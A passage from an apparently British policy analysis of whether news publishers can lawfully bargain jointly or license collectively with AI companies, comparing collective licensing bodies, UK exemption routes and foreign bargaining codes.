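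The publishers would argue that the market is wide and has many alternatives, and could add that members would still compete for readers and advertisers. The second point would not help much, because the condition concerns the products that the agreement covers, which here are licences. The first is awkward for anyone who also wants joint bargaining to raise fees, because the agreement is easiest to defend when its members gain least from it. In the five-outlet example, two outlets that join forces gain only £0.25m each, because the developer can still use the other three. If all five join, each gains £1.5m, but the developer has no other outlets to use.

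### Matching the power of large buyers

Many publishers feel that no newspaper can bargain with Google on equal terms, so newspapers should be allowed to bargain together. Economists call this argument countervailing power, a term John Kenneth Galbraith introduced in 1952 to describe strong buyers that hold powerful sellers in check. Loertscher and Marx acknowledged in *Countervailing Power* (2019) that the idea has popular appeal but has met with scepticism and proved difficult to formalise. It is no defence in itself under UK law, so the publishers would have to show that matching the buyer's power produced benefits that met the four conditions.

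There is good reason to think that Google, at least, has more bargaining power than publishers. Cohen and Davies (2026) argued in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* that Google uses its power as a dominant buyer (monopsony power) to dictate unfavourable terms for publishers' content. But Szpunar assumed nearly the opposite in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court.

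Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles in 2023 and 2024. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and Advocate General Szpunar gave a non-binding opinion on them on 3 November 2026. Szpunar recommended that the judges decline to answer the two questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

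On grounding, Szpunar proposed that a chatbot should need permission either when it gets around a publisher's measures to restrict scraping, or when its answer reproduces an article's expression so recognisably that a reader can do without the original. Szpunar thought these rights would leave publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately.

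Schrepel criticised that reasoning for ignoring what each side could do if they reached no deal. Szpunar had noted earlier in the opinion that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become less visible in search. That publisher could lose most of its readers, while Google could use another publisher's report. Schrepel counted 34 points in the opinion that rest on premises about the market, 18 of them without a source. None of the 34 cites a competition authority, although five such authorities had examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020.

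This criticism is convincing about Google, but it helps SPUR less. Schrepel's account of a chatbot provider moving on to the next publisher fits the first model, in which outlets are substitutes. Each outlet is weak because it competes with the others, and bargaining together would remove that competition. Publishers are also weak because Google uses one set of bots for two purposes, but this does not apply to an AI company that has no search engine sending readers to newspapers. That problem calls for a remedy against Google, which the CMA has already ordered to let publishers leave its AI features while staying in search.

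Competition authorities are more lenient towards joint buying than joint selling, partly because they expect joint buying to lower prices for consumers, as Ostrovsky noted. But a stronger buyer does not always benefit the public. In *Bilateral monopoly revisited*, a CMA discussion paper that gives the author's own views, Toxvaerd (2025) modelled a single seller and a single buyer that resells to consumers. A more powerful buyer could increase or reduce the amount sold, depending on costs, demand and the type of contract.

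News articles are an extreme case, because an extra copy costs almost nothing. Suppose that users' demand for AI answers, in millions, is 20 minus the price in pence. If the AI company sets the price it pays for articles, Toxvaerd's formulas imply that it pays publishers next to nothing per answer and sells 10 million answers at 10p. If a joint seller sets the price, it charges 10p per answer, and the AI company adds its own margin and sells only 5 million answers at 15p. Users are better off when the AI company sets the price, but publishers could not fund a newsroom on that income. The model leaves this problem out, because in the model the articles exist whatever publishers earn.

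The harm to users depends heavily on the type of contract. If the two sides also negotiate the number of answers, or agree on a flat fee, the AI company sells 10 million answers at 10p whichever side is stronger. Bargaining power then affects only how they divide the £1 million. A joint flat fee would therefore harm users less than a joint version of the pay-per-use charge that David Buttle favours.

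A joint price would also apply to AI companies that have no buying power. A start-up might have so few customers that each value in the five-outlet example falls to a tenth. It would keep £1.75m if the outlets bargained separately and £1m if they bargained jointly. If it had to spend £1.2m building its product before negotiating, it would go ahead only if it expected separate bargaining. The large developer, which keeps at least £10m, could afford the same investment either way. Joint bargaining could therefore protect Google, which the coalition was formed to counter, from new rivals.

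Penningtons' *Rights holders and generative AI companies* notes that small developers may also find compliance costs harder to absorb. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written for the Like Company case, raises the possibility of a "licensing economy" in which multinationals from outside Europe supply AI as a service.

The publishers could limit the harm to competition by bargaining jointly only with the largest AI companies and dealing separately with everyone else. This narrower agreement would be easier to defend, but it would limit the harm only if members did not use the joint price as a starting point in talks with start-ups. They would still risk heavy fines if their own reading of section 9 proved wrong, unless ministers first excluded the agreement from the Chapter I prohibition.

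## Licensing through a collective body instead

Composers, authors and newspapers have for decades sold licences at a common price through collective licensing bodies, without needing a ministerial exclusion. SPUR says it is not such a body, but some of its members already use one. During 2026, collective bodies in Britain and the United States set up licences for AI companies.

### From a publisher's mandate to its share of the fees

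A publisher first gives the body a mandate, a contract setting out which titles it may license, for which uses and in which countries. If the mandate is non-exclusive, the publisher can still sell the same rights itself. The body then draws up a tariff, a scale of charges that applies to all customers of the same kind. Customers usually buy a blanket licence, which lets them use anything in the body's catalogue for one fee. They report what they have used, or the body estimates it from samples. The body then deducts its costs from the fees and divides the rest among its members.

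In 1996, British newspapers set up the Newspaper Licensing Agency, now NLA Media Access, to collectively license the copying of articles inside companies and public bodies. One customer agreed to pay £13,041.70 before VAT for a year's licence from July 2025, according to a notice on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2025). That sum is too small to justify negotiating separately with each of the 300 or more publishers that the PPA counted in the agency's catalogue.

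An AI licence could work similarly. Suppose an AI company earns £10 million from a news product and pays a collective body 20% of it, or £2 million. The body keeps £200,000 for its costs and divides the rest among its members by points. A member earns one point each time the product uses one of its articles to check a fact, and three each time an answer displays and credits one. If members earn 9 million points in total, each point is worth 20p. A local paper whose articles were used to check 50,000 facts would get £10,000, and a news agency with 1 million credited displays would get £600,000.

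The members of that body have agreed on a price and on how much one kind of use is worth compared with another. A collective body needs a rule for this because it has one sum of money to divide. SPUR could not safely attach the same points to the events in its telemetry standard.

These arrangements are voluntary. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) distinguishes them from a statutory licence, under which a government sets the rate and the owner cannot refuse. It adds that rights holders sometimes opt in only after the body has negotiated the terms, so a publisher may see the price before it commits. An extended collective licence also covers owners who never joined, unless they opt out. UK law allows extended licences with government authorisation, but the British AI scheme described below is opt-in.

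### Why a common price can be lawful

The main justification for collective licensing is that a single licence replaces many negotiations. Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which manages collective licensing for British publishers, represents over 4,500 of them and paid out more than £48 million in 2024/25, according to ALPSP (2025), a trade body for learned publishers. Most of them would never negotiate with an AI company individually, because the legal fees would exceed the value of the licence. A collective licence can therefore create sales that competition between publishers would not have produced.

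Non-exclusive mandates limit the harm, because an AI company that dislikes the joint price can still buy licences from publishers separately. But if every member refers AI companies back to the collective body, the mandates are exclusive in practice.

Customers of a British collective licensing body can also ask a specialist tribunal to reduce its fees. An AI company that suspected SPUR's members of fixing a fee would instead have to bring a damages claim or persuade the CMA to investigate.

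Collective licensing is not exempt from competition law. In *Tournier*, a 1989 case about the fees French discotheques paid for music, the European Court of Justice accepted that collective management pursues a legitimate aim, and said that a body's contracts with users restrict competition only if they go further than that aim requires. In 2008 the European Commission ordered 24 music societies to drop rules that had stopped composers from choosing which society to join. A large body may also be dominant, and the Chapter II prohibition in the Competition Act forbids dominant firms from abusing their position, for example by charging unfair prices.

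### The 2016 regulations and the Copyright Tribunal

Britain regulates these bodies under the Collective Management of Copyright (EU Directive) Regulations 2016, which remain in force after Brexit. They apply to organisations whose main purpose is managing copyright for more than one owner and that are either controlled by those owners or non-profit. SPUR is non-profit but does not manage anyone's copyright, so the regulations do not apply to it.

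A body covered by the regulations must admit members on objective, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria. Members may choose which rights and types of work to hand over, and may withdraw on no more than six months' notice. The body must negotiate with customers in good faith and set tariffs that are reasonable in relation to the economic value of the use. It must normally pay members within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money, and it must publish an annual transparency report. The Intellectual Property Office enforces the rules and can fine a body up to £50,000, which is small compared with the turnover-based fines for a cartel.

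The stronger check on prices is the Copyright Tribunal. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a customer, or an organisation representing customers, can refer a licensing scheme to it. The tribunal can confirm the terms or change them, as it considers reasonable, and must look at what similar customers pay. A company that has been unreasonably refused a licence can also apply. After an order, a customer that pays the amount set and keeps to the other terms is in the same legal position as a licence holder, so the licensing body can't punish a successful complaint by withholding its catalogue.

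A newspaper that licenses only its own staff's work generally falls outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The Financial Times can therefore ask OpenAI for any fee it likes, while a collective body that included the Financial Times might have to justify its tariff to the tribunal. This is a disadvantage of joining for a publisher strong enough to sell alone.

### Meltwater's challenge to the newspapers' fees

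The Newspaper Licensing Agency's dispute with Meltwater shows how this works, and it concerned a product somewhat similar to grounding. Meltwater searched news websites for words its customers had chosen, then sent them reports with the headline, opening words, a short extract and a link for each article it found.

In 2009 the agency announced new licences for this business, to start in January 2010. Monitoring companies would need one to search newspapers' sites, and their customers would need another to receive the results. Meltwater was willing to take a licence but disputed the terms, so it went to the Copyright Tribunal. The Public Relations Consultants Association supported it on behalf of the customers.

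The agency meanwhile asked the High Court to rule that customers needed a licence. It won there in 2010 and in the Court of Appeal in 2011. In February 2012, the tribunal kept the basic structure of two licences but changed the terms and cut the charges. Meltwater's side estimated that customers across the industry would save about £24 million over three years.

Meltwater's side also won an important point on appeal. The Supreme Court concluded in 2013 that someone who only reads an article on a screen does not need a licence for the temporary copies their computer makes, and the EU's highest court agreed in 2014. Customers who received Meltwater's reports by email still needed a licence, because those copies were not temporary.

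An AI company could use the same procedure against a collective tariff for grounding, without having to prove that the publishers had formed a cartel. The process could be slow, as Meltwater waited about two years for a decision on price. The tribunal also has power only over acts that need permission under UK copyright law. A developer that trains its model abroad and needs no UK licence can decline to buy one, so it has no reason to refer the tariff.

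### Broadcast Music v CBS and the consent decrees

American law reached a similar result through an antitrust case. In 1969 the television network CBS sued the two main music licensing bodies, ASCAP and Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI). Each sold a blanket licence to perform every song in its catalogue, usually for a percentage of the broadcaster's revenue. CBS said that thousands of competing songwriters were fixing a price, which was literally true, and an appeal court held the practice unlawful under the per se rule.

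The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1979 by eight votes to one. It reasoned that a broadcaster needed immediate access to millions of songs and could not negotiate with each owner before every programme. No songwriter could sell such access alone. The blanket licence was to some extent a new product made from individual songs, and nobody could offer it without setting a price for it. Courts therefore had to weigh its harms and benefits. The case went back to the appeal court, where CBS lost in 1980 because it could realistically have bought licences directly from songwriters and publishers.

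Both bodies also worked under consent decrees, court-approved settlements with the Justice Department that date from 1941. The decrees preserve members' freedom to license directly and require the bodies to license anyone who applies. If the two sides cannot agree on a fee, a federal judge in New York sets it, though BMI's decree did not include this procedure until 1994. An applicant can use the music while the judge decides, so neither body can threaten to withhold it.

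This reasoning partly fits news. Which articles a chatbot needs depends on what users ask, so instant access to thousands of sources is worth more than separate contracts. But AI companies have launched news products with only a few licensed outlets, and half a dozen national newspapers can each negotiate with the largest buyers. A joint licence covering only those six would look much more like a common price for licences the buyer could have bought separately. The argument that a collective licence is a new product gets stronger as it covers more publishers that no buyer would have approached individually.

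### The Copyright Licensing Agency's AI licence

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) licenses copying from books, magazines and journals on behalf of PLS and its counterpart for authors, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. The CLA first promised an AI training licence for the third quarter of 2025, then moved the launch to 2026. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that publishers could opt in from March 2026.

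The scheme covers text for training, fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model) and grounding. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* explains that publishers choose which works to offer and for which of these uses. AI companies can then obtain the works, for a fee, from an online store that CLA has built. CLA also offers licensees an indemnity, and says the scheme will work alongside publishers' direct deals. The store is helpful for the competition analysis because an individual publisher could not supply a single source of rights-cleared text.

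CLA had begun early discussions with AI companies by March, but it has not announced a price or a licensee. After a publishing conference in the autumn, PLS was still calling collective licensing a "possible route" for publishers. According to a figure given at the conference, known AI data licensing deals had brought in $3.2 billion since 2023, so AI companies were already licensing data without waiting for the collective scheme.

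A more modest CLA licence is already in use. Since 1 May 2025, CLA's new and renewed licences for companies and public bodies have let staff put copyright text into AI tools as prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025). The licences limit what staff may do with the results and do not cover AI training. CLA also told the UK Parliament that it planned a premium version for businesses that want to retrieve text automatically. The organisation that uses the AI tool pays for these licences, not the company that built the tool.

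### NLA Media Access

NLA Media Access would be the more natural choice for newspapers, because it already has their mandates to license other uses. The Intellectual Property Office of Ireland's *RIGHTSHOLDERS REPRESENTED BY NLA MEDIA ACCESS LTD* (2025) includes Associated Newspapers, which publishes the Daily Mail, and Blog Preston. The Mail's owner and Blog Preston have since joined SPUR.

The agency has been slower than CLA on AI. In March 2026 it was considering plans for its own AI licence, separate from the CLA scheme, and it has not published a tariff. Its other plans for the year included bot detection and advisory services, which help publishers protect articles but do not sell them.

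The agency's existing licences show that a publisher can belong to a collective body without taking part in every licence the body sells. When the agency introduced an option that let customers view articles for up to a year, the licence covered its whole catalogue except the Financial Times.

NLA's ordinary customers also differ from AI developers. NLA sells to many offices, none of which could sensibly negotiate with every newspaper, whereas the main AI developers are few and have large legal departments. The saving from a collective AI licence would therefore go mostly to small publishers and small developers, and a tariff for them would be easier to justify than one for the Guardian's dealings with Google.

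### The RSL Collective becomes the Internet Licensing Collective

The RSL Collective, the licensing arm of the group behind the Really Simple Licensing standard, started in September 2025 and was the first of these bodies to announce a paying AI licensee for its new kind of blanket licence. On 12 November 2026 it relaunched as the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), with Yahoo's AI search engine, Yahoo Scout, as its first customer. According to its launch statement, quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026), the collective included more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. It had about 1,500 media members earlier in the year.

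Yahoo pays a blanket fee to use members' content in Scout's answers. Doug Leeds, who co-founded the collective, would not disclose the amount. He told Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, that the fee depends on revenue and that new companies could therefore afford to enter the market. Digiday had earlier reported that the model would probably also include minimum payments, and a high minimum would reduce that advantage for start-ups.

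Members' shares depend on how much of their content an answer uses and whether it credits them. For example, content used to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results displayed with credit to the Associated Press (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

Yahoo's deal is a weak test of demand, because Yahoo was already one of the publishers the collective represents. *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) lists it among them. As a potential recipient of licence fees, Yahoo has a reason to help establish the system that pays them. A licence with OpenAI or Google would be much better evidence of what an independent buyer will pay. Guaglione also reported an estimate by Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue.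 That figure comes from an economic model, and nobody outside the deal can compare it with Yahoo's actual rate.

Its membership terms are flexible. John Boyden, its head of partnerships, told Veseling that publishers pay nothing to join, can join one month and leave the next, and should make a direct deal if they can get a better one. According to the Reuters Institute, they can also withdraw particular articles or stay out of a licence with a particular AI company. A publisher may stay out of a licence for its own reasons, but if several agreed to stay out of the same company's licence, they would be organising a boycott.

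A competition lawyer would worry more about the collective's early publicity. At its launch it said it would "establish fair market prices and strengthen negotiation leverage for all publishers", as quoted in Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*. ASCAP and BMI won their case by showing that they sold something new, and greater leverage over buyers would not have helped them. The collective often compares itself with ASCAP, but it has no consent decree under which an AI company that objected to its price could ask an American judge to set a fair one. If the collective's licence covered British copyright, the company could probably go to the UK's Copyright Tribunal.

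### Denmark's single negotiator

Danish publishers have gone furthest in licensing collectively. In 2021 they set up the Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO), which represents almost all of the country's news industry, including its public broadcaster. Its mandate first covered search engines, social media and news apps, and its members extended it to generative AI after ChatGPT appeared.

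When the Reuters Institute examined it in 2026, DPCMO had interim agreements with five search engines, including Google and Bing, covering the short extracts they show in results. It was still arguing with Google over the final price. It had also licensed ProRata, a company that builds AI search tools for publishers' sites, to create a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed content. Neither DPCMO nor any individual Danish news organisation had an agreement with OpenAI.

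Karen Rønde, DPCMO's chief executive, said that OpenAI and Google, the maker of Gemini, did not dispute having trained on Danish articles but would not pay for them. DPCMO announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn in February 2026. It accuses OpenAI of training on its members' work until at least the summer of 2024, and of offering them no way to opt out until at least the summer of 2023.

The Danish group included nearly all of the country's publishers, but it did not get OpenAI to agree to a deal. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who used to work for Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seems to sign one publisher in each country, usually the largest. If so, Denmark's largest publisher may have given up a deal by staying with the group, while the smaller ones gave up very little. A British group would need to be careful, because if every newspaper refused to make separate deals,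 an AI company would have no other seller of live national news.

### How these bodies differ from SPUR

| Organisation | Who sets the AI licence price | Who may join | Can members deal alone? | Oversight beyond general competition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | Each publisher | News publishers and their trade bodies | Yes | None |
| CLA and PLS scheme | CLA, in talks with AI companies | Publishers of all kinds and sizes | Yes | 2016 regulations and Copyright Tribunal |
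| NLA Media Access | No AI tariff published | Newspaper, magazine and news website publishers | They can stay out of some licences | 2016 regulations and Copyright Tribunal |
| ILC | ILC, in talks with AI companies | Publishers, creators and online platforms | Yes | No consent decree; Copyright Tribunal possible for British rights |
| DPCMO | DPCMO, in talks with technology companies | Danish news publishers and broadcasters | None had a separate OpenAI deal in early 2026 | Danish rules based on the 2014 EU directive |

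SPUR has the lightest supervision because it does the least. If its board began to negotiate fees, it would not have the legal position of a collective body without mandates from its members, a licence to sell and a fair way to distribute the money. With those in place, it would come under the 2016 regulations and the Copyright Tribunal, and the CMA could still object to a common price if the publishers did not need one.

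Publishers can use both kinds of organisation. Leeds named the Guardian and the Associated Press, both founding members of SPUR, as members of the RSL Collective. Some of the collective's listed supporters may only have endorsed its technical standard, without letting it license their articles.

### Whether collective licensing would "minimise the outcome"

The Guardian's presence on that list is surprising because its chief strategy officer, Douglas McCabe, told the June 2026 congress that collective licensing would minimise the outcome. Tobitt reported that McCabe was answering a question about SPUR founders that already had AI deals.

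McCabe did not explain the remark, but it makes sense for a large publisher. Payment by use barely reflects how hard an article is to replace. In the earlier example, an exclusive that an AI company displayed and credited in 50,000 answers would earn £30,000, even if it had persuaded thousands of people to subscribe to the chatbot. A newspaper negotiating alone could ask for a share of that benefit, and would also avoid the Copyright Tribunal. Once an AI company has licensed a newspaper's articles through a collective body, it has little reason to pay the newspaper again for the same use.

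The argument is weaker for publishers as a whole. When outlets are substitutes, a group that includes all of them can charge more than they could separately, provided that no member makes its own deals. But a lawful collective body lets its members make their own deals. McCabe may well be right about the kind of collective licensing that competition law allows, because the features that make it lawful also limit how much the body can charge.

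For small publishers, even a small share of a collective fee is better than what most of them get now. Boyden said that compensation for the vast majority of publishers is "effectively zero". CLA's general counsel, Serena Dederding, told a UK parliamentary committee that direct deals tend to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers. Sajeeda Merali, chief executive of the PPA, said many of its members lack the scale "to influence the deal room". Tom West, who runs PLS, thinks a collective licence could be used to sell niche material that AI companies would struggle to gather from many separate owners. Joint licensing of niche titles also does the least harm to competition, because few of them are substitutes for each other.

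Some evidence suggests that such a market exists. About 5,000 of the 30,000 publishers on Factiva, Dow Jones's business information service, have agreed to license their content for AI, according to Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers*. The money comes from companies whose internal AI tools retrieve articles, and Factiva is a commercial marketplace, not a collective body. The uptake suggests that small publishers will opt in when somebody else handles the sale, although five in six publishers on Factiva have not.

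Louis Dreyfus, the chief executive of Le Monde, doubts collective action in general, including SPUR's standards work. He told the congress that it can make a publisher "less agile, less powerful" because responsibility becomes diluted, and that Le Monde would not pay fees to let others lead. Le Monde has less need for collective action because it already has its own AI licences and expected to sign more in 2026. But his point about agility is fair, since CLA's licence has slipped by at least a year and Danish publishers have spent years trying to agree a price with Google.

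Chinnappa would like a collective agreement to be a "base layer" that reaches every publisher, with room for larger publishers to sell something extra. This is legally attractive because a collective body could license articles from local papers and specialist magazines at a modest tariff, while the Financial Times and the Guardian competed to sell exclusive stories, archives or faster access. The large publishers would have to keep whatever they wanted to sell separately out of the basic licence.

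SPUR could help such a scheme without joining it, by setting a common format for the usage reports a collective body needs. West said in March that PLS was in contact with SPUR and saw opportunities to work together on licensing standards. The PPA is both a part-owner of PLS and an affiliate member of SPUR, so PLS and SPUR need a firm rule about what information they share. PLS can tell SPUR which data it needs to divide the fees, but if it also passes on what an AI company has offered, SPUR's members will learn the price of a competing licence before they negotiate their own.

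## Obtaining a legal exemption for joint bargaining

A collective licensing body can usually justify its common price only if its members remain free to sell licences themselves. If the Guardian, the Telegraph and the Financial Times wanted to negotiate jointly with Google or OpenAI and make no separate deals, they would almost certainly need the state to exempt them from the Chapter I prohibition. Several governments have granted or considered such exemptions, but British publishers have mostly asked for other measures.

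### Who has asked for an exemption

SPUR's published aims do not include an exemption, and a coalition whose members make their own deals has no obvious need for one. Other British bodies want the state to make technology companies pay. The News Media Association, the trade body for national and local newspapers, urges the CMA in *Digital Markets* to prioritise "payment-for-content conduct requirements". CGTN (2026) reported that the think tank IPPR wants governments to require fair payment and collective licensing deals that include a wide range of publishers.

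The closest thing to a British request for joint bargaining concerns the CMA's final offer mechanism. Hausfeld's *Broken News* explains that this lets the CMA choose between two sides' proposed payment terms if a powerful digital firm has broken a rule on fair payment. The News Media Association argued that the CMA should decide whether publishers may take part as a group mainly on the basis of whether they want to. That would allow joint bargaining only within a procedure run by the regulator, which is much narrower than a general exemption.

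Small publishers know that competition law restricts them, but they have not asked for immunity either. Impress' *Response to the Competition and Market Authority's (CMA) Consultation* is a joint submission by a press regulator and four trade bodies, one of which, the Independent Community News Network, later joined SPUR. They wanted the CMA to bring forward measures such as payment for content or compulsory negotiation. They also complained that publishers would have to compare traffic figures with competitors to prove Google had changed its search rankings unfairly, which might itself break competition law. They proposed that the CMA collect the figures and publish anonymous totals.

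The American News/Media Alliance, which has campaigned for an exemption in the United States, told the CMA that it wanted to strengthen publishers' "collective bargaining position". To do this, it asked for controls simple enough that small publishers would use them to withhold their work from Google's AI. It argued that if only large publishers did so, Google could rely on smaller sites that rewrite the large publishers' stories. This kind of leverage needs no exemption, because each publisher decides separately whether to withhold its work.

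Anyone who asked for an exemption would have to answer the advice that the CMA and Ofcom, the communications regulator, gave ministers in November 2021. In the CMA's *Platforms and content providers, including news publishers* (2021), they accepted that joint bargaining would mean fewer negotiations and would particularly help small publishers. But they feared that publishers would share price information and then compete less in other areas, such as advertising. They called an exemption "disproportionate to the problem", partly because publishers could already negotiate through collective licensing bodies. They also cited the Cairncross Review, a government-commissioned inquiry into the future of journalism, which had pointed out that publishers might struggle to agree among themselves.

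That advice is now five years old and predates ChatGPT by a year. The regulators also had not examined the alternatives to their preferred code of conduct in detail. But Parliament has since given the CMA the powers they recommended, so a minister could reasonably tell publishers to rely on those powers before seeking an exemption.

### A new Act of Parliament

An Act of Parliament would give publishers the strongest protection, because Parliament can exempt any conduct from the Competition Act and no British court could strike the exemption down. Under the UK's trade agreement with the EU, exemptions from competition law should be transparent and proportionate to a legitimate public policy aim, but an AI company could not use the agreement to overturn the exemption.

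Parliament has made similar exemptions before. The Agriculture Act 2020 exempts some agreements among farmers who belong to officially recognised producer organisations. Farmers selling to a few supermarket chains have much the same complaint as publishers selling to a few AI companies. When Parliament passed the Competition Act in 1998, it also excluded the arrangements through which ITV's regional companies shared a national schedule, because a separate regime already governed them. Parliament relied on some form of official supervision in both cases, so publishers should expect any exemption for them to involve supervision too.

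An Act of Parliament would suit news publishers best, because it could also name the AI companies concerned, require them to negotiate, and appoint an arbitrator. It would probably also take the longest to obtain. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government proposed no intervention in the licensing market, so publishers would first have to change ministers' minds and then get a bill through Parliament despite lobbying by some of the world's richest companies.

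### A public policy exclusion order

A public policy exclusion order takes specified agreements outside the Chapter I prohibition. The Business Secretary can make one if they find "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". It can cover a single agreement or a whole category, and it can apply to past conduct. The order does not need the CMA's agreement or Parliament's advance approval, though Parliament can annul it.

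The best-known example is the groceries order of March 2020, made when shoppers were emptying supermarket shelves at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. It let competing supermarkets coordinate limits on purchases, share staff and delivery vehicles, and tell each other which products were running short. It did not let them share information about costs or prices. Bar-Isaac and Withers list similar orders for health services and Solent ferries during the pandemic, and for shortages of fuel and carbon dioxide.

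News publishers would be asking for an exemption for conduct that the groceries order did not cover. They would also have to persuade the minister that their circumstances were exceptional. That argument could be weakened by the fact that newspapers have been losing advertising for two decades and some already have AI licences. An AI company could ask a court to review the minister's decision.

These obstacles are serious but may not rule out an order. Ministers have made such orders outside emergencies. Three orders between 2006 and 2008 let defence companies cooperate on warships, guided weapons and nuclear submarines. But the government was the customer in those cases and wanted the cooperation, whereas AI companies, the publishers' customers, would object. An order would become more plausible if, for instance, several local newspaper groups were about to close and a short period of joint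 negotiation could realistically save them.

### A block exemption

A block exemption automatically protects every agreement that fits a published description. The CMA must first conclude that agreements of that kind are likely to meet the four conditions of the section 9 exemption. It then consults and makes a recommendation to the Business Secretary, who can accept it, change it or do nothing.

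Public transport offers the most useful precedent. In 2001 ministers exempted ticketing schemes in which competing bus companies sell a travelcard valid on all their services. The companies could agree on the travelcard's price, but each had to set its own fares independently. Passengers therefore gained a new product and could still buy a cheaper ticket from a single company.

Local and specialist publishers could similarly offer a joint licence at a common price, while each title also sold its own licence separately. The CMA could cap the size of participating publishers and exclude any scheme whose members refused to sell individually.

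National newspapers would fit much less well, because their joint price would probably fail the section 9 conditions. The CMA could not honestly recommend a block exemption for agreements that it expected to fail those conditions.

Even a suitable exemption might get little use. Bar-Isaac and Withers reported that when the CMA consulted on renewing a block exemption for rail, road and inland waterway transport, it received only five responses, and the rail industry showed little awareness of the exemption. They also noted that the exemptions for joint research and for specialisation have no dedicated guidance and very little case law. A small publisher without a competition lawyer would need plain instructions and probably a standard form.

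### CMA guidance or a promise not to investigate

The CMA can act without a minister by publishing guidance or by announcing that it will not prioritise enforcement against a certain kind of agreement. No statute sets a specific test for such a statement. The CMA decides how to use its resources, although a court could intervene if it acted irrationally.

In November 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said it would not prioritise investigating price discussions between manufacturers whose medicines are used together in combination therapies, if the companies met certain conditions. Suppose a cancer medicine costs the National Health Service (NHS) £2,000 a month and patients usually take it for ten months. A second medicine keeps them alive for another ten months, during which they continue to take the first. The NHS would have to spend an extra £20,000 per patient on the first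 medicine even if the second were free, and it might decide that the combination was poor value. The two manufacturers, which may be competitors, can solve this problem only by discussing how to reduce the total price.

Publishers should be careful about relying on this precedent. The manufacturers' medicines are used together, so cooperation could bring patients a treatment that the NHS would otherwise refuse. National newspapers are mostly substitutes for one another as sources for an AI answer, and they would be cooperating to charge more, which the CMA would have little reason to ignore. It might be more sympathetic to small publishers who wanted to discuss a joint, non-exclusive licence, especially as it published advice in May 2025 on how universities could collaborate.

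A statement would be quick to obtain but would offer the weakest protection. It would not stop an AI company from suing publishers for damages, and the CMA could withdraw it. Bar-Isaac and Withers argue that businesses are less willing to collaborate when legal protection is weak, particularly if they have little to gain.

None of the four instruments would bind the European Commission or an American court. Bar-Isaac and Withers found that global businesses often follow the strictest regulator's rules. A British exemption would therefore be most useful to British publishers licensing articles for use in Britain, and much less useful to a group that included Mediahuis and the New York Times.

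### What other countries have tried

Foreign exemptions differ most in whether technology companies have to take part. Some only allow publishers to negotiate together, while others also press the companies to reach a deal.

| Model | Who may bargain | With whom | On what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's bargaining code (2021) | Registered news businesses, alone or in groups | Platforms that ministers designate | Payment for news on the platform | Voluntary deals under threat of designation |
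| Australia's class exemption (2021) | Businesses with turnover below A$10 million | Any supplier or customer | Price and other terms | Simple legal protection, but no duty on the other side |
| New Zealand's authorisation (2022) | News Publishers' Association and participating publishers | Google and Meta | Payment and terms for news | Permission to negotiate, but no power to compel |
| Canada's Online News Act (2023) | Eligible news businesses, alone or in groups | Google and Meta | Payment for news on the platform | Google pays C$100 million a year; Meta blocked news |
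| Germany's press cooperation rule (2017) | Newspaper and magazine publishers | Any business partner | Commercial but not editorial cooperation | Relief from German law only |
| South Africa's media inquiry (2025) | News media, if they obtain an exemption | AI companies | Use of their content | Google agreed a R688 million package with the regulator |
| US Journalism Competition and Preservation Act | Small and medium-sized publishers and broadcasters | The largest online platforms | Price and terms of access to news | Never became law |

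Australia is the most instructive case because it has tried several approaches. Its News Media Bargaining Code protects publishers that negotiate together with a platform that ministers have designated as subject to the code. If the two sides cannot agree, each submits a final offer and arbitrators choose one of them, which gives both sides a reason to make moderate offers. Suppose the arbitrators think a group's news is worth A$4 million a year. If the platform offers A$1 million and the publishers demand A$10 million, the platform wins because its offer is closer. If the publishers had asked for A$6 million, they would have won.

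The code had an effect before arbitrators had decided any cases. Ministers had designated no platforms by October 2021, but several people told the CMA that the threat of designation had led Google and Facebook to sign voluntary agreements. The press reported that these were worth more than A$200 million a year in total. However, Facebook refused to make deals with the public broadcaster SBS and with The Conversation, a site written by academics. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, said it would not renew its agreements. The government responded by proposing a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers.

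Small Australian publishers could bargain jointly without waiting for a designation. The Australian competition regulator authorised Country Press Australia, which represents regional newspapers, and a group of commercial radio stations to bargain with Google and Facebook. Since June 2021, a class exemption has also let any group of small businesses bargain jointly after submitting a short form. Its annual turnover limit of A$10 million per business, roughly £5 million, would cover many local news sites but no national newspaper. The exemption does not allow a collective boycott, and the customer can refuse to negotiate.

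New Zealand's regulator used a different test and asked whether the public benefits of joint bargaining outweighed the loss of competition. It authorised the News Publishers' Association to negotiate on behalf of participating publishers, but NZME, which owns the New Zealand Herald, made its own deal with Google. In 2023 the government introduced a bill to compel technology companies to bargain, which suggests that permission alone had not worked well. A later government paused the bill.

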